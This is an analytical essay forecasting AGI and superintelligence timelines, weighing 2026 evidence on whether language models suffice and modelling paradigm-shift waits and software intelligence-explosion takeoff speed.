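| GPT-5 and its successors will bring small improvements and meaningless benchmark jumps | Mostly wrong, judging by longer tasks and new proofs |
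| Reinforcement learning will not help much where results are hard to check | Unresolved |
| Reports of AI making discoveries by itself will prove misleading or cherry-picked | Wrong in mathematics, if the proofs hold up |
| Other views of AI progress will lose their plausibility by the end of 2025 | Wrong |
| LLMs will be useful tools in the 2030s, but not AGI | Unresolved |

Ruthenis expected LLMs to beat FrontierMath, so that result alone doesn't count against him. But he made an explicit exception for mathematics as a whole, writing that if LLMs solved it, he couldn't estimate the consequences and the rest of his predictions might be invalid. The proofs reported in November make that exception relevant. In fairness, he used "GPT-6" to mean a model trained with thousands of times more compute, perhaps in 2029, and OpenAI has since used the name for something else.

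He also predicted that progress would stop tracking general intelligence. This prediction gets a little support from Mowshowitz's *AI #197* (2026), which finds OpenAI's newest model, GPT-6.2 Astra, more intelligent than its predecessor but less useful in many ways.

OpenAI itself reported the 98% score on FrontierMath. The score is for a corrected set of 43 problems, which Epoch AI published in June 2026 after finding errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. Scores from before and after the correction are not directly comparable.

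People who doubted LLMs had often cited the ARC tests, whose puzzles are easy for humans and can't be solved from memory. When ARC Prize released ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, the best model scored 0.5%. On the Standard harness, GPT-5.6 Sol later scored 7.8% and Astra scored 62.7%. As The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* explains, many reports instead compared Sol's 7.8% with the 99.9% Astra scored on a different harness. Astra scored 96.7% on that harness even with its reasoning effort set to none. The Standard harness scores still rose eightfold between two models of the same year, and they showed within six months that the 0.5% in March was not a permanent limit.

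### Research that no program can score

Open-ended research is a better test of the remaining doubts. Kirgis and colleagues gave an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One question concerned the personas that LLMs adopt, and the other was how to detect when the data in a table no longer resemble what a model learned from. The agent had six days, $3,000 of model usage and a separate budget for chips to answer each question. For each question, the original authors then graded the agent's paper as if they were reviewing it for the conference.

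The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired broken computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. Of the 11 collaborators Kirgis and colleagues had surveyed beforehand, 9 expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't fix. But the authors rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

The failures came from poor judgment. Both agents began with ideas similar to the authors' own, then dropped them after weak tests on small or artificial datasets. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after 5. The other failed to build a detector with the few signals it tried and concluded that no such signal could work. When AI reviewers repeatedly told the agents that their drafts weren't good enough, the agents added caveats, and they finished with more than half of their model budget unused.

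A second run on one of the questions, with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, failed in much the same way. The sample is still tiny, and the graders knew that an AI had written the papers. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. They couldn't test Anthropic's strongest model because Anthropic had limited the model's abilities in AI research, and the study came out before GPT-6 Astra was released.

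The AI reviewers noticed many of the flaws that the human experts later criticised, which offers some hope for the LLM route. If a model can judge research better than it can produce it, developers could use its judgments as the score in reinforcement learning and train models on problems without a checkable answer. But both papers were bad, so the experiment can't show whether the reviewers would recognise a good one.

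OpenAI's data from its own researchers support the same conclusion. Over six months, people had to intervene at least once in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully. Another AI agent judged which tasks had succeeded, and OpenAI left out the uncertain cases. High-level planning made up only a tiny share of what the agents wrote. OpenAI nevertheless says it has built an "automated research intern", meaning a system that does well-defined tasks under human direction. It next aims to build an automated researcher by March 2028 that would also set its own research questions, according to Fortune (2026).

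AI may speed up research a great deal before it can do that. METR attributed most of Anthropic's recent acceleration to AI's help, and Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic wrote in the revised filing for its share sale that it "may imminently meet" its own definition of dramatic acceleration due to AI. Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know how much of frontier AI development depends on open-ended questions and how much consists of improving known measures. If it is mostly the latter, LLMs could automate most AI research while still failing tests like theirs.

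### What AI researchers say about the current approach

Few surveys ask directly whether current methods can reach human-level AI. In the best known, conducted by a 2025 Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) panel on the future of AI research, 76% of 475 respondents considered it "unlikely" or "very unlikely" that "scaling up current AI approaches" would yield AGI.

The result is weaker evidence against LLMs than it first appears. A respondent who expected AGI to be an LLM with better memory could have answered "unlikely", because adding memory goes beyond scaling up. The question also gave no date and didn't define AGI. Respondents answered before the results of 2026, which changed what it is reasonable to think about LLMs and mathematics.

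If Byrnes's impression is right, nearly everyone in AI safety and governance expects the opposite of most survey respondents. Each group might be selecting for people who already hold its majority view. The survey is therefore a reason for forecasters to keep some probability on other routes, but the 76% of respondents who hold this view doesn't mean there is a 76% chance that LLMs will fail.

### Turning the evidence into a probability range

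One way to combine all this is to start from somebody's earlier probability and adjust it for what has happened since. The calculation uses odds, which are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it isn't:

new odds = old odds × (probability of the evidence if LLMs suffice / probability of the evidence if they don't)

Greenblatt's 65% and the 20% from the discussion of *A Bear Case* are good starting points because both date from 2025 and so don't include the evidence from 2026. If both apply to the years before 2035, they describe roughly the same event. Suppose a forecaster thinks the successes in mathematics and on ARC-AGI-3 were twice as likely if LLMs suffice, and the failures in open-ended research were 1.5 times as likely if they don't. Greenblatt's odds of 1.86 then become 1.86 × 2 / 1.5, or about 2.5, a probability of 71%.

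The table repeats this for three readings of the evidence. The multipliers are judgments, chosen to show how much they matter.

| Weight given to the successes and to the failures | Starting from 20% | Starting from 65% |
|---|---|---|
| Successes 4, failures 1.5 | 40% | 83% |
| Successes 2, failures 1.5 | 25% | 71% |
| Successes 1 (no evidence either way), failures 2 | 11% | 48% |

The top row seems fairest for automating AI research, because Ruthenis allowed for mathematics as an exception and the acceleration at Anthropic bears directly on this milestone. That row gives a range of 40% to 83%, conditional on AGI arriving before 2035. In every row, the two starting points still differ by at least 37 percentage points after the update, so the evidence from 2026 has not settled the argument.

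The range should be lower for ASI. Greenblatt's guesses of 65% for the earlier milestone and 30% for ASI imply that LLMs that reach the milestone would go on to become ASI a little under half the time. Applying that ratio to the earlier range gives about 18% to 38%. This assumes that both guesses carry the same condition, which he doesn't say.

A calculation like this can easily count the same evidence twice. Five new proofs by similar models are not independent evidence, because they all show that LLMs are good at problems with checkable answers. A single striking score can also mislead, as the 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 did, and two rejected papers deserve the same caution.

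Changing the definition of success after seeing the results does more damage, and both sceptics and optimists are tempted to do it. Readers of *A Bear Case* argued over whether completing a Pokémon game at the first attempt should count as a sign of AGI, and OpenAI now says GPT-5.6 Sol has beaten *Pokémon FireRed*. Sceptics can reasonably reply that the game turned out to be easier than people thought, as chess did, but if they explain away every result like this, nobody can test their view. Optimists make the opposite mistake if they count an AI research intern that needs supervision as an automated researcher.

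The remedy is to write down in advance what result would change the forecast, and by how much. For instance, the next generation of agents could write papers answering ten research questions like those of Kirgis and colleagues. A forecaster might decide beforehand to double the odds that LLMs can reach human-level AI if the original authors would accept three of the papers, and to halve the odds if they would accept none.

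## Estimating when a different kind of AI would arrive

If LLMs can't become AGI, the timeline depends on when somebody finds another way to build it. Forecasters can't extrapolate that date from a trend, so they have to estimate it from how often AI research has produced major discoveries in the past, or from their own sense of how close the alternatives are.

The resulting dates are often vague. Sarma and colleagues describe "paradigm shift advocates", including LeCun, who think the foundations of deep learning (training neural networks with many layers) are sound but not enough alone. These advocates think AGI is plausible in the next few decades, whereas "scaling maximalists" expect it in the late 2020s or early 2030s.

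### A rule based on the age of the last discovery

In *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander accepts for the sake of argument that AGI needs a new paradigm, but denies that this makes AGI distant. He pictures AI methods as a family tree, in which today's chatbots are close relatives and share a more distant ancestor with other kinds of neural network. The estimate depends on where AGI branches off. LeCun expects the first AGIs to use deep learning but not LLMs, which puts the branch just before the transformer. Gary Marcus, another prominent critic of LLMs, expects a combination of deep learning and something else, which puts it further back.

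Alexander then estimates the wait for an equally large advance with Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb that whatever has lasted a long time will probably last a long time more. He gives only his results, but they follow from a short derivation. Suppose the gap between two comparable advances lasts T years, and a years of it have passed. If today is equally likely to fall anywhere in the gap, the fraction a/T is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. The remaining wait is longer than t years only when a/T is less than a/(a + t), so

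P(wait > t) = a/(a + t)

The chance of an advance within t years is t/(a + t), where a is the age of the last advance. This chance is one half when t = a, so the median wait equals the age of the last advance. It is one quarter when t = a/3, which gives the 25th percentile. The table applies this rule to dates from Alexander's list of landmarks, but he calculates only the waits for transformers and deep learning himself.

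| Last comparable advance | Age in 2026 | 25th percentile | Median wait | Chance within ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain-of-thought reasoning, 2024 | 2 years | 8 months | 2 years | 83% |
| Tuning on human feedback, 2022 | 4 years | 16 months | 4 years | 71% |
| Transformers, 2017 | 9 years | 3 years | 9 years | 53% |
| Modern deep learning, 2010 | 16 years | 5 years | 16 years | 38% |
| Multi-layer networks, 1967 | 59 years | 20 years | 59 years | 14% |

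Alexander concludes that even people who think AGI needs another advance as big as the transformer or deep learning should see a 25% chance of that advance within three to five years, about when LLM enthusiasts expect AGI. The same rule also gives a 25% chance that the next transformer-sized advance takes more than 27 years, and a 25% chance that the next one on the scale of deep learning takes more than 48. The tail is so heavy that the average wait is infinite, so only the percentiles are useful.

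### How much the answer depends on which discoveries count

The ten-year chance ranges from 14% to 83% depending on which past advance the forecaster picks. Alexander thinks AGI will very likely use neural networks, because the brain is one, and will probably use deep learning, which is a reason not to start from 1967. He takes the transformer as the other starting point because that is where sceptics usually say the field went wrong. These arguments about what AGI will look like are reasonable, but they affect the forecast much more than Lindy's Law does.

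The ages also depend on hindsight. Few people in 2017 knew that the transformer would lead to ChatGPT. Someone may have published an equally important idea in 2023 without anyone noticing. If so, the gap has already ended and the rule is measuring the wrong thing.

*Bathing Machines and the Lindy Effect* raises two more problems with predicting with the rule, namely how to define the thing whose age counts and how often to update. Updating changes the forecast considerably. In 2026, the median date for the next transformer-sized advance is 2035. If none has appeared by 2031, the last one will be 14 years old and the median will be 2045. Each year without a discovery makes the median date two years later, so a forecaster using the rule should expect to revise the date repeatedly.

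Discoveries may get harder as researchers use up the easy ones, but Alexander argues that fields also attract more researchers, which tends to keep the time between advances roughly constant. Because the number of AI researchers has grown unusually fast, he expects the next paradigm sooner than the rule predicts and treats the waits it predicts as an upper bound. But many of the new researchers work on LLMs rather than on alternatives to them, so the effort going into a replacement may have grown much less than the field has.

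### When an equally large advance is not enough

The transformer was a huge advance but did not produce AGI by itself, so the next advance of that size might not either. A second derivation of the rule can account for this. Suppose large advances arrive at random at a constant average rate, and the forecaster initially treats every order of magnitude for that rate as equally likely. One advance came a years ago and none has come since. Averaging over the rates that fit this history again gives a/(a + t) as the probability that no other large advance arrives in the next t years.

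If only a share p of such advances are good enough for AGI, the formula becomes

P(wait for a sufficient advance > t) = a/(a + p × t)

With p = 1/3, every wait becomes three times as long. Alternatively, AGI might need several advances, each as large as the last. The chance of getting k of them within t years is

P(k advances within t) = (t/(a + t))^k

| Assumption | Last advance | 25th percentile | Median wait | Chance within ten years |
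|---|---|---|---|---|
| The next advance suffices | Transformers | 3 years | 9 years | 53% |
| One advance in three suffices | Transformers | 9 years | 27 years | 27% |
| AGI needs two advances | Transformers | 9 years | 22 years | 28% |
| The next advance suffices | Deep learning | 5 years | 16 years | 38% |
| One advance in three suffices | Deep learning | 16 years | 48 years | 17% |
| AGI needs two advances | Deep learning | 16 years | 39 years | 15% |

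(Taking a third of 53% would give only 18%. That is too low, because it ignores the chance that a second or third advance within the ten years is the one that works.)

The one-in-three figure is invented, and the record could justify a lower one. Alexander lists six landmarks from the 1950s to 2024, and none has produced AGI. A standard way to estimate a success rate from a short record is to add one success and one failure to the count. Here that gives 1/8, which cuts the ten-year chance for transformer-sized advances to 12%. But this method assumes separate attempts, and each landmark built on the earlier ones, so the next might succeed because most of the other pieces are already in place.

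These adjustments weaken Alexander's conclusion without reversing it. A ten-year chance of 15% to 30% is still too large to justify putting off thinking about AGI. But it doesn't support his suggestion that needing a new paradigm makes little difference to the timeline. Either adjustment raises his 25th percentile from 3–5 years to 9–16 years.

### Estimates from people who expect language models to fall short

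In *Foom & Doom 1*, written in mid-2025, Byrnes says the next paradigm is "probably 5 to 25 years" away, or between 2030 and 2050. He stresses that nobody knows.

He argues against longer waits by pointing to how quickly the field has changed. LLMs didn't exist at the start of 2018, and GPT-4 came out in 2023. In 2012, even deep learning in general got little attention. He argues against shorter waits based on his own impression of where the research stands and how fast it has been moving. He still considers a wait until 2050 possible, because some simple ideas take a surprisingly long time to find. People could have put wheels on suitcases decades before they did, and the study of cause and effect in statistics remained confused until Judea Pearl and others supplied a simple framework.

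Byrnes's range is much narrower than Alexander's rule implies. The rule puts only about 38% of the probability between 5 and 25 years if the last comparable advance was the transformer, and 37% if it was deep learning. Byrnes has looked closely at the research he is forecasting, which could justify a narrower range, but his main evidence for the lower end is a personal impression that outsiders can't check.

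A more sceptical commenter on the same post sees no compelling reason to expect a much better paradigm within 5 or 10 years if LLMs don't scale to AGI. Neuroscience is an old field and still hasn't found the brain's core algorithm, if there is one. On this view, the success of LLMs is the only reason anyone expects AGI soon, so if LLMs stall, forecasts should return to the long timelines people held before. The commenter suspects many people keep expecting AGI within about a decade out of habit.

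The person replying to the sceptic argues that experiments using a human lifetime's worth of computation have only just become affordable, and that a new paradigm could build on LLMs even if LLMs fall short. They give about a 20% chance of AGI over the next decade if current progress fizzles. The sceptic then says the two of them may not disagree after all.

In an online debate in October 2025, Byrnes's opponent put the chance of AGI by 2032 well below 0.1%, and called it extremely unlikely that a new paradigm could go from conception to working AGI within seven years. Byrnes thought 0.1% was far too confident even if LLMs are a dead end, but said he would not have objected to a figure under 20%. Under Alexander's rule, a 0.1% chance over seven years would mean that the last comparable advance was about 7,000 years ago.

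Researchers with their own plans for replacing LLMs don't promise quick results. LeCun published his plan in 2022, and two years later he said that human-level AI would take at least another decade and probably much longer. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning who published a rival plan in 2022, gave a 25% chance of understanding intelligence by 2030, which may not mean having built it. People tend to be optimistic about their own projects, so if these dates are wrong, they are probably too early.

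Byrnes agreed with his opponent that going from the first obscure paper to ASI takes much longer than seven years. But he argued that many research programmes have already been running for years or decades without attracting attention, and that one of them could be near the end of that process. An outsider would see little progress until shortly before it succeeded.

Greenblatt, commenting on *Foom & Doom 1*, gives a 10% chance that a sudden large paradigm shift or burst of algorithmic progress causes a jump worth at least two years of ordinary AI progress before AI can fully automate AI research. He gives a 20% chance that such a jump happens before extremely capable ASI. These estimates exclude new paradigms that improve gradually, so the chance of any new paradigm arriving could be higher.

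Several of these estimates are similar over ten years, though the agreement is weaker than it looks. Spreading Byrnes's probability evenly between 5 and 25 years gives a 25% chance within the first ten. The reply to the sceptic gives 20%, and the rule gives 27% if one in three transformer-sized advances would be enough. But two of the figures come from the same discussion, the third depends on an invented fraction, and some refer to AGI while others refer to the paradigm that would lead to it. A forecaster could reasonably start from about 25%, but should also try 10% and 40%.

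### The delay between invention and use

Five years passed between the invention of the transformer and the release of ChatGPT. Alexander thinks most of that time went into scaling up, which companies have now done. If someone invents a new paradigm in 2030, he expects that any leading laboratory that believes in it could quickly supply enough compute to train models the size of a human brain. Byrnes similarly argues that companies had to build huge data centres and train many specialists between 2018 and 2023, and that the next paradigm would not have to wait for either.

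The delay between inventing a new paradigm and putting it to use leaves less time to find one. If the paradigm has to be in use within ten years and needs five years of development, somebody has to invent it within the first five.

| Delay from invention to use | Chance of use within ten years, transformer-sized advance | Chance of use within ten years, advance on the scale of deep learning |
|---|---|---|
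| None | 53% | 38% |
| 1 year | 50% | 36% |
| 5 years | 36% | 24% |

Some discoveries have taken much longer to produce results. Backpropagation, the usual method for calculating how to adjust a neural network's parameters, dates from 1970, about four decades before AlexNet, the image classifier that convinced most of the field that deep learning worked. This example supports Alexander more than it seems to, because the delay was mostly due to a lack of computing power and data, and companies now have plenty of both.

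His argument is weaker if the new paradigm needs analog or brain-inspired chips, because today's data centres contain almost none, or if the system has to gather its experience in the physical world.

LeCun's project gives some idea of how long development can take even with money and expertise. According to The News International's *Yann LeCun’s ‘world model’ AI vision challenges LLM road to superintelligence*, he published the underlying plan in 2022 but has given no definite date for the first world model from his company, AMI. It therefore seems reasonable to assume a delay of one to five years after invention, closer to one year for algorithms that run well on existing chips.

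### Whether language models would find their own successor

All of these estimates could be too long if LLMs speed up the search. Kokotajlo expects paradigm shifts to follow soon after AI accelerates research, and Alexander expects progress to quicken once AIs contribute. Byrnes disagrees, because he thinks LLMs will help researchers find the next paradigm only as useful tools, the way PyTorch (a programming library for neural networks) and Google already do.

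If one in three transformer-sized advances would suffice, the ten-year chance is 27%. AI could raise that chance by speeding up the search. If it doubled the pace after three years, the ten years would contain as much research as 17 years at today's pace, and the chance would rise to 39%. If it instead made the search ten times as fast after three years, they would contain as much as 73 years, and the chance would be 73%.

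Doubling is plausible, given the 1.9-fold acceleration that METR measured at Anthropic. But Anthropic was improving LLMs, with clear measures of success and a method already known to work. Searching for a replacement for LLMs is much more open-ended. The agents in Kirgis and colleagues' study dropped good ideas after weak tests, and agents like these would probably discard a new paradigm that overtakes transformers only at large scale.

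However, not all of Byrnes's own examples have held up. He used the Riemann Hypothesis to show that a problem can stay unsolved for a long time despite a large prize, and might still have a simple solution. If the reported proof is correct, an LLM has since helped to solve it, which would make LLMs more than a convenient tool in mathematics. It would be weaker evidence about how much LLMs can help with learning algorithms, because there is no equivalent of Lean, which checks proofs, for checking in advance that an algorithm will scale to AGI.

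LLMs could still help a great deal without good research judgment. Byrnes thinks progress towards brain-like AGI depends on researchers who experiment with small models and publish their results. Agents that can code and run hundreds of such experiments would let each researcher test many more ideas, even if people still chose which ones to test.

How much LLMs can help find a successor also depends on why one is needed. If LLMs fall short of AGI because they can't choose good research directions, they will be of limited use in finding an alternative, but they might still be excellent AI researchers if the problem is that they can't learn on the job for months or control a robot. A forecaster should therefore not combine a stall caused by poor research judgment with a tenfold speed-up in research.

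Byrnes doesn't think his view of the future depends much on who discovers the new paradigm. Even if LLMs find it almost by themselves, he is mainly concerned with what happens afterwards. But who discovers it matters a lot for the timeline, because a successor found by LLMs can't arrive until LLMs are good enough to find it.

### How much effort goes into alternatives

AMI is one of the best-funded attempts to replace LLMs. The News International reports that AMI raised $1.03 billion from investors including Cathay Innovation and Bezos Expeditions to build world models with lasting memory and the ability to plan. The company wants to work with manufacturers, biomedical firms and robotics companies, and eventually to build a "universal world model" as the basis for general intelligence.

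By comparison, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, according to a count that Tom's Hardware reported after their first-quarter results. AMI's round is about 0.14% of that. Other groups are also working on alternatives, such as the researchers following Sutton's plan and the company Numenta, which bases its designs on a theory of the cortex. Even if all these groups together had ten times what AMI raised, they would have about 1.4% of the four firms' planned spending.

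The comparison exaggerates the disadvantage, because the $725 billion is one year's spending on buildings and equipment, some of it for ordinary cloud computing, while AMI's money can pay for several years of research. Assuming, for illustration, that each researcher costs $500,000 per year, $1.03 billion would support about 400 people for five years. If Byrnes is right that a new algorithm needs little hardware, the number of capable people looking for it matters much more than the number of chips. Money for them may still be hard to find. Sutton has said that fundamental AI research outside the mainstream is hard to fund.

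Companies could also redirect much of their LLM spending to a new paradigm. The chips that train LLMs can train other kinds of neural network, and the engineers who manage large training runs would be useful for almost any successor. Alexander thinks the leading laboratories already have proposals for new paradigms. He expects them to ignore these while LLMs keep improving, then try them all if progress stops, with only a few months of confusion before scaling continues from where it left off. He therefore recommends that even people who doubt LLMs can reach AGI extrapolate from them.

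This argument is hard to reconcile with his waiting-time rule. If the laboratories won't seriously look for an alternative until LLMs stall, the nine years since the transformer are weak evidence of how long a determined search would take. It could take much less time, as he expects. But "a few months" assumes that one of the existing proposals works, and nobody has shown that any of them does. Investors might also respond to a stall by cutting their spending instead of paying for a search with no obvious end.

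Genewein and colleagues call it "near impossible" to predict true paradigm shifts and their effects, although they don't think forecasters should dismiss the possibility on that account. Like Alexander, they expect such shifts to come as a response when the current paradigm reaches its ceiling. A forecaster who agrees can split the date into parts:

date of use = date LLMs stall + time to find an alternative + time to develop it

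If LLMs stall at the start of 2031, a six-month search and one year of development would bring the new paradigm into use by mid-2032. A nine-year search and five years of development would delay that to 2045. It could arrive earlier if researchers already working on alternatives discover it, because they have no reason to wait for LLMs to stall.

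## Estimating takeoff speed if language models automate AI research

If LLMs automate AI research, forecasters next have to estimate how long it will take to get from there to ASI. No past trend covers this period, because people have directed nearly all AI research so far. Forecasters instead model the research process and estimate most of the inputs from today's LLMs.

### How AI research can speed itself up

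If an AI finds a way to train models with half the computation, its developer can train a more capable model on the same chips, and that model finds the next improvement sooner. Two things slow this loop down. Researchers tend to find the easiest improvements early, so each further gain takes more work. They also need chips to test ideas by training models, and better software doesn't supply more chips.

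In a software intelligence explosion, AI improves its own software and progress accelerates without added hardware. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, by Tom Cunningham of METR and eight co-authors, shows that fully automating AI research wouldn't necessarily cause one. Progress would still slow down if each round of improvement made the next one harder by more than it sped up the research. This contradicts the mathematician I. J. Good's 1965 claim that machines able to design better machines would "unquestionably" cause an intelligence explosion.

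Their starting point is a growth equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995:

dA/dt = R^λ × A^(1−β)

Here A is algorithmic efficiency and R is research effort. The exponent λ measures how much extra effort speeds up progress, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. The returns to research are r = λ/β. When effort grows steadily, efficiency doubles r times for every doubling of effort.

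If AI does all the research and every doubling of efficiency doubles the research effort, A can replace R, and the growth rate becomes proportional to A^(λ−β). Growth then accelerates if λ is larger than β, that is, if r is above 1. If λ = 1, each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before.

For example, if LLM efficiency triples each year, it doubles every 7.6 months. If full automation initially makes progress 2.5 times as fast (an invented figure), the first doubling takes 3 months.

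| r | 1st doubling | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | Ten doublings in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.0 months | 2.1 | 1.5 | 1.1 | 10 months |
| 1.2 | 3.0 months | 2.7 | 2.4 | 2.1 | 19 months |
| 1 | 3.0 months | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 30 months |
| 0.8 | 3.0 months | 3.6 | 4.2 | 5.0 | 74 months |

With r = 2, infinitely many doublings would fit into a little over 10 months, so in practice progress would hit a limit the equation leaves out. With r = 0.8 there is no explosion, but the first three doublings still take only 11 months, compared with 23 months before automation.

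### Estimating r from language-model data

Nobody can observe r directly, so Cunningham and colleagues estimate it by dividing the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. This method is valid while efficiency grows at a steady rate. LLM efficiency has roughly tripled each year. The staff of leading AI companies has grown two- to threefold a year and the world's stock of AI chips about 3.3-fold, so Cunningham and colleagues assume that research effort has also tripled each year. That gives r = 1, the border between acceleration and slowdown.

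Other published efficiency figures give much higher or lower values of r. A tenfold yearly gain, which is Epoch AI's best guess when post-training is included, gives r = 2.1. If efficiency doubles only every 13 months, as Forethought calculates for a fixed amount of compute, r is about 0.6.

These estimates treat staff and chips as one combined input, but in a software intelligence explosion only research labour grows. If a company spends its budget efficiently, each input's share of spending shows how much that input matters. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' pay makes up about a third of the cost of developing a model. At that share, doubling the labour raises total research effort by only 26% (2^(1/3) = 1.26), and r would have to exceed 3 for progress to accelerate.

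That calculation assumes that labour is equally important however much of it there is. The benefit of extra labour shrinks towards zero if research can't proceed without more experiments, but shrinks much less if AI researchers can replace experiments with careful thought. Cunningham and colleagues cite one attempt to measure this, which was inconclusive. They also cite an estimate that experiments used about 90% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024, while final training runs used only 10%.

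### Davidson and Houlden's estimate

In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) estimate that once AI can fully automate AI research, software improvements alone have about a 60% chance of compressing more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20% chance of compressing more than ten years into less than one. A year of progress means a year at recent rates, including the contribution of new chips.

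Their result depends on the initial speed-up from automation, on r, and on how far software can improve. In the example above, three years of progress at tenfold a year is a 1,000-fold gain in effective compute, or about ten doublings. With r = 2, a 2.5-fold initial speed-up is enough to fit them into a year, but the speed-up has to be about fourfold with r = 1.2 and more than sixfold with r = 1.

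The limits of software are the most speculative input. Davidson and Houlden interviewed people about how much more efficient than the brain a learning system could become, and had others review the guesses. In a discussion of the paper, one of the two agreed that the true uncertainty is much wider than the range in their simulations, and that a wider range would put more probability on very dramatic explosions.

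Davidson and Houlden mainly look at how much less compute AI needs to reach the same performance, and they convert every gain into a number of extra parallel workers. The AI Futures Project also objects to this choice of measure, because it thinks the quality of the AI's research decisions matters more.

### The takeoff half of the AI Futures Model

The second half of the *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* covers progress from the Automated Coder to the superhuman AI researcher, which makes human researchers obsolete, and then to ASI. The group defines ASI as an AI whose lead over the best humans is twice as large as the best humans' lead over the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks.

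Once AI writes all the code, faster coding helps less and less because an AI company runs short of compute for experiments. Further acceleration then has to come mainly from research taste, which is skill at choosing research directions, selecting experiments and learning from the results. A researcher with better taste makes more progress with the same compute.

The group summarises this with a ratio, b, which compares how long AI takes to double its contribution to research speed with how long the previous doubling took, if only taste is improving. If b is below 1, each doubling is faster than the last. The estimate of b combines how much more a top researcher gets from each experiment than a median researcher does, how quickly AI's taste improves as effective compute grows, and how quickly ideas get harder to find.

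In the median case b is 1.2, so each doubling takes 20% longer than the last, much like the r = 0.8 row above. But doublings get faster in 38% of the simulations, and in 17% they speed up at least as sharply as in the group's earlier *AI 2027* model, where each took about 0.7 times as long as the one before. The new median b is higher than in that model mostly because the group now expects taste to improve more slowly.

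Takeoff can still be quick when b is above 1, because the full model also adds new chips every year and better coding continues to contribute a little. With Lifland's settings, the model gives a 26% chance of going from the Automated Coder to ASI within one year and a 43% chance within three. He raises these to 30% and 60%. He raises the three-year figure more because the model leaves out AI's possible effects on chip design, chip production and the rest of the economy. He also expects a company with a vast supply of AI labour to switch to research that needs fewer experiments.

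Kokotajlo trusts the model less for takeoff than for timelines. He thinks disagreements about its structure matter more than the exact values of its parameters. In the model, early AGI tends to go with fast takeoff, because the same assumptions drive both. He isn't sure this is right, because late AGI could also lead to fast takeoff. Companies will have accumulated enormous computing power by then, and the first AGI may use it so inefficiently that there is a lot of room for quick gains.

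### Which inputs would change for a different kind of AI

Most of these inputs come from LLMs. The last column shows which way each one might move for a system that needed little compute or data.

| Input | Where the estimate comes from | Possible change |
|---|---|---|
| Returns to research, r | Growth in LLM efficiency and in AI companies' staff and chips | Higher if many easy improvements remain, lower if the first version is already close to the limit |
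| Need for experiment compute | LLM research and training budgets | Smaller, which speeds up takeoff |
| Supply of data | An assumption that data keeps pace with algorithms, as for LLMs | Less of a constraint, unless the system has to gather its experience in real time |
| Pace at which research taste improves | How quickly AI has passed through the human range on various metrics | Faster if the system learns from few examples, slower if it lacks an LLM's knowledge of published research |
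| Gap between top and median researchers | Estimates about human researchers | Little change |
| Capability gained from better efficiency | LLM benchmark scores compared with training compute | Unknown |
| Room for improvement before the limits | Interviews about how far software could surpass the brain | Smaller if the system already learns as efficiently as a brain |

The need for experiment compute is the factor that most clearly makes acceleration harder. If training runs became cheap enough that labour made up two thirds of research costs instead of one third, the r needed for acceleration would fall from 3 to 1.5. But a field with cheap experiments might also use up its easy discoveries sooner, which would lower r itself.

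### How scale-dependent algorithms affect the odds of an explosion

Gundlach and colleagues found that most past efficiency gains depended on scale. Whether future gains will too matters a great deal for a software intelligence explosion, which adds no chips. Forethought argues in its notes that the finding could make an explosion either less or more likely.

A fast takeoff is arguably less likely because progress at fixed compute has been slower than the usual figures suggest. Using the 13-month doubling time lowers r to 0.6. Without the switch to transformers, the doubling time would be far longer.

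Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme version in which capability equals min(A, T) × T, where T is training compute. With T fixed at 100, raising A from 50 to 100 doubles capability from 5,000 to 10,000. Raising A again to 200 adds nothing, so automated researchers could produce excellent algorithms that were useless until the company bought more chips.

One argument that an explosion is more likely is that larger training runs make new kinds of improvement worth finding. If so, the record at small scale is weak evidence of how many improvements exist at large scale. Forethought gives the example of a company that increases its training runs from 10^27 to 10^32 FLOP before an explosion begins. Its AI researchers might then find many algorithms that nobody could have used, or even tested, at the smaller scale.

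Cunningham and colleagues give another reason not to treat past progress at fixed compute as a ceiling. Companies may have found algorithms that work best at large scale because they kept buying more chips and had no reason to look for other kinds. An AI that had to improve itself on a fixed set of chips would look for methods that get more out of small runs, as university researchers already do.

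Only the pessimistic case rests on a measured rate, although that rate depends on a long extrapolation. An r below 1 therefore seems reasonable for an explosion that starts soon and gets no new chips. If the explosion starts after years of further scaling, the range should be wider in both directions. The correction also matters less in forecasts like the AI Futures Project's, where the chip supply keeps growing during takeoff.

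### Why an acceleration could stop short of superintelligence

AI is likely to help with some parts of research much more than with others. Suppose training a model involves two steps that each use half the computation, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI eliminated the computation for that step, the total would fall by only half. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a growth spurt, because progress speeds up and then stalls until AI can also improve the other step.

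The acceleration could also stay confined to certain abilities. Improvements to training code are easy to score automatically, so AI might become superhuman at optimising algorithms without improving nearly as fast at medicine or running a company. AI research would then accelerate without necessarily leading to ASI as the AI Futures Project defines it. But an AI optimising algorithms might discover a method of learning from very little data, which would extend the progress to other abilities.

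### What measurements from 2026 show

Benchmarks can't show how much AI speeds up AI research, as Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* points out, so the best evidence comes from inside AI companies. In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues used some of it to estimate whether the feedback was already strong enough to sustain an acceleration without any growth in staff or chips. Their condition is

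r × (gain in research effort per unit of capability) × (gain in capability per unit of efficiency) > 1

They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index. The index's past relationship with training compute puts the last factor at about 6.5. If r = 1, each additional index point would have to raise research effort by about 15% (1/6.5 = 0.15). Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met the condition if switching models had made its research 15% more productive.

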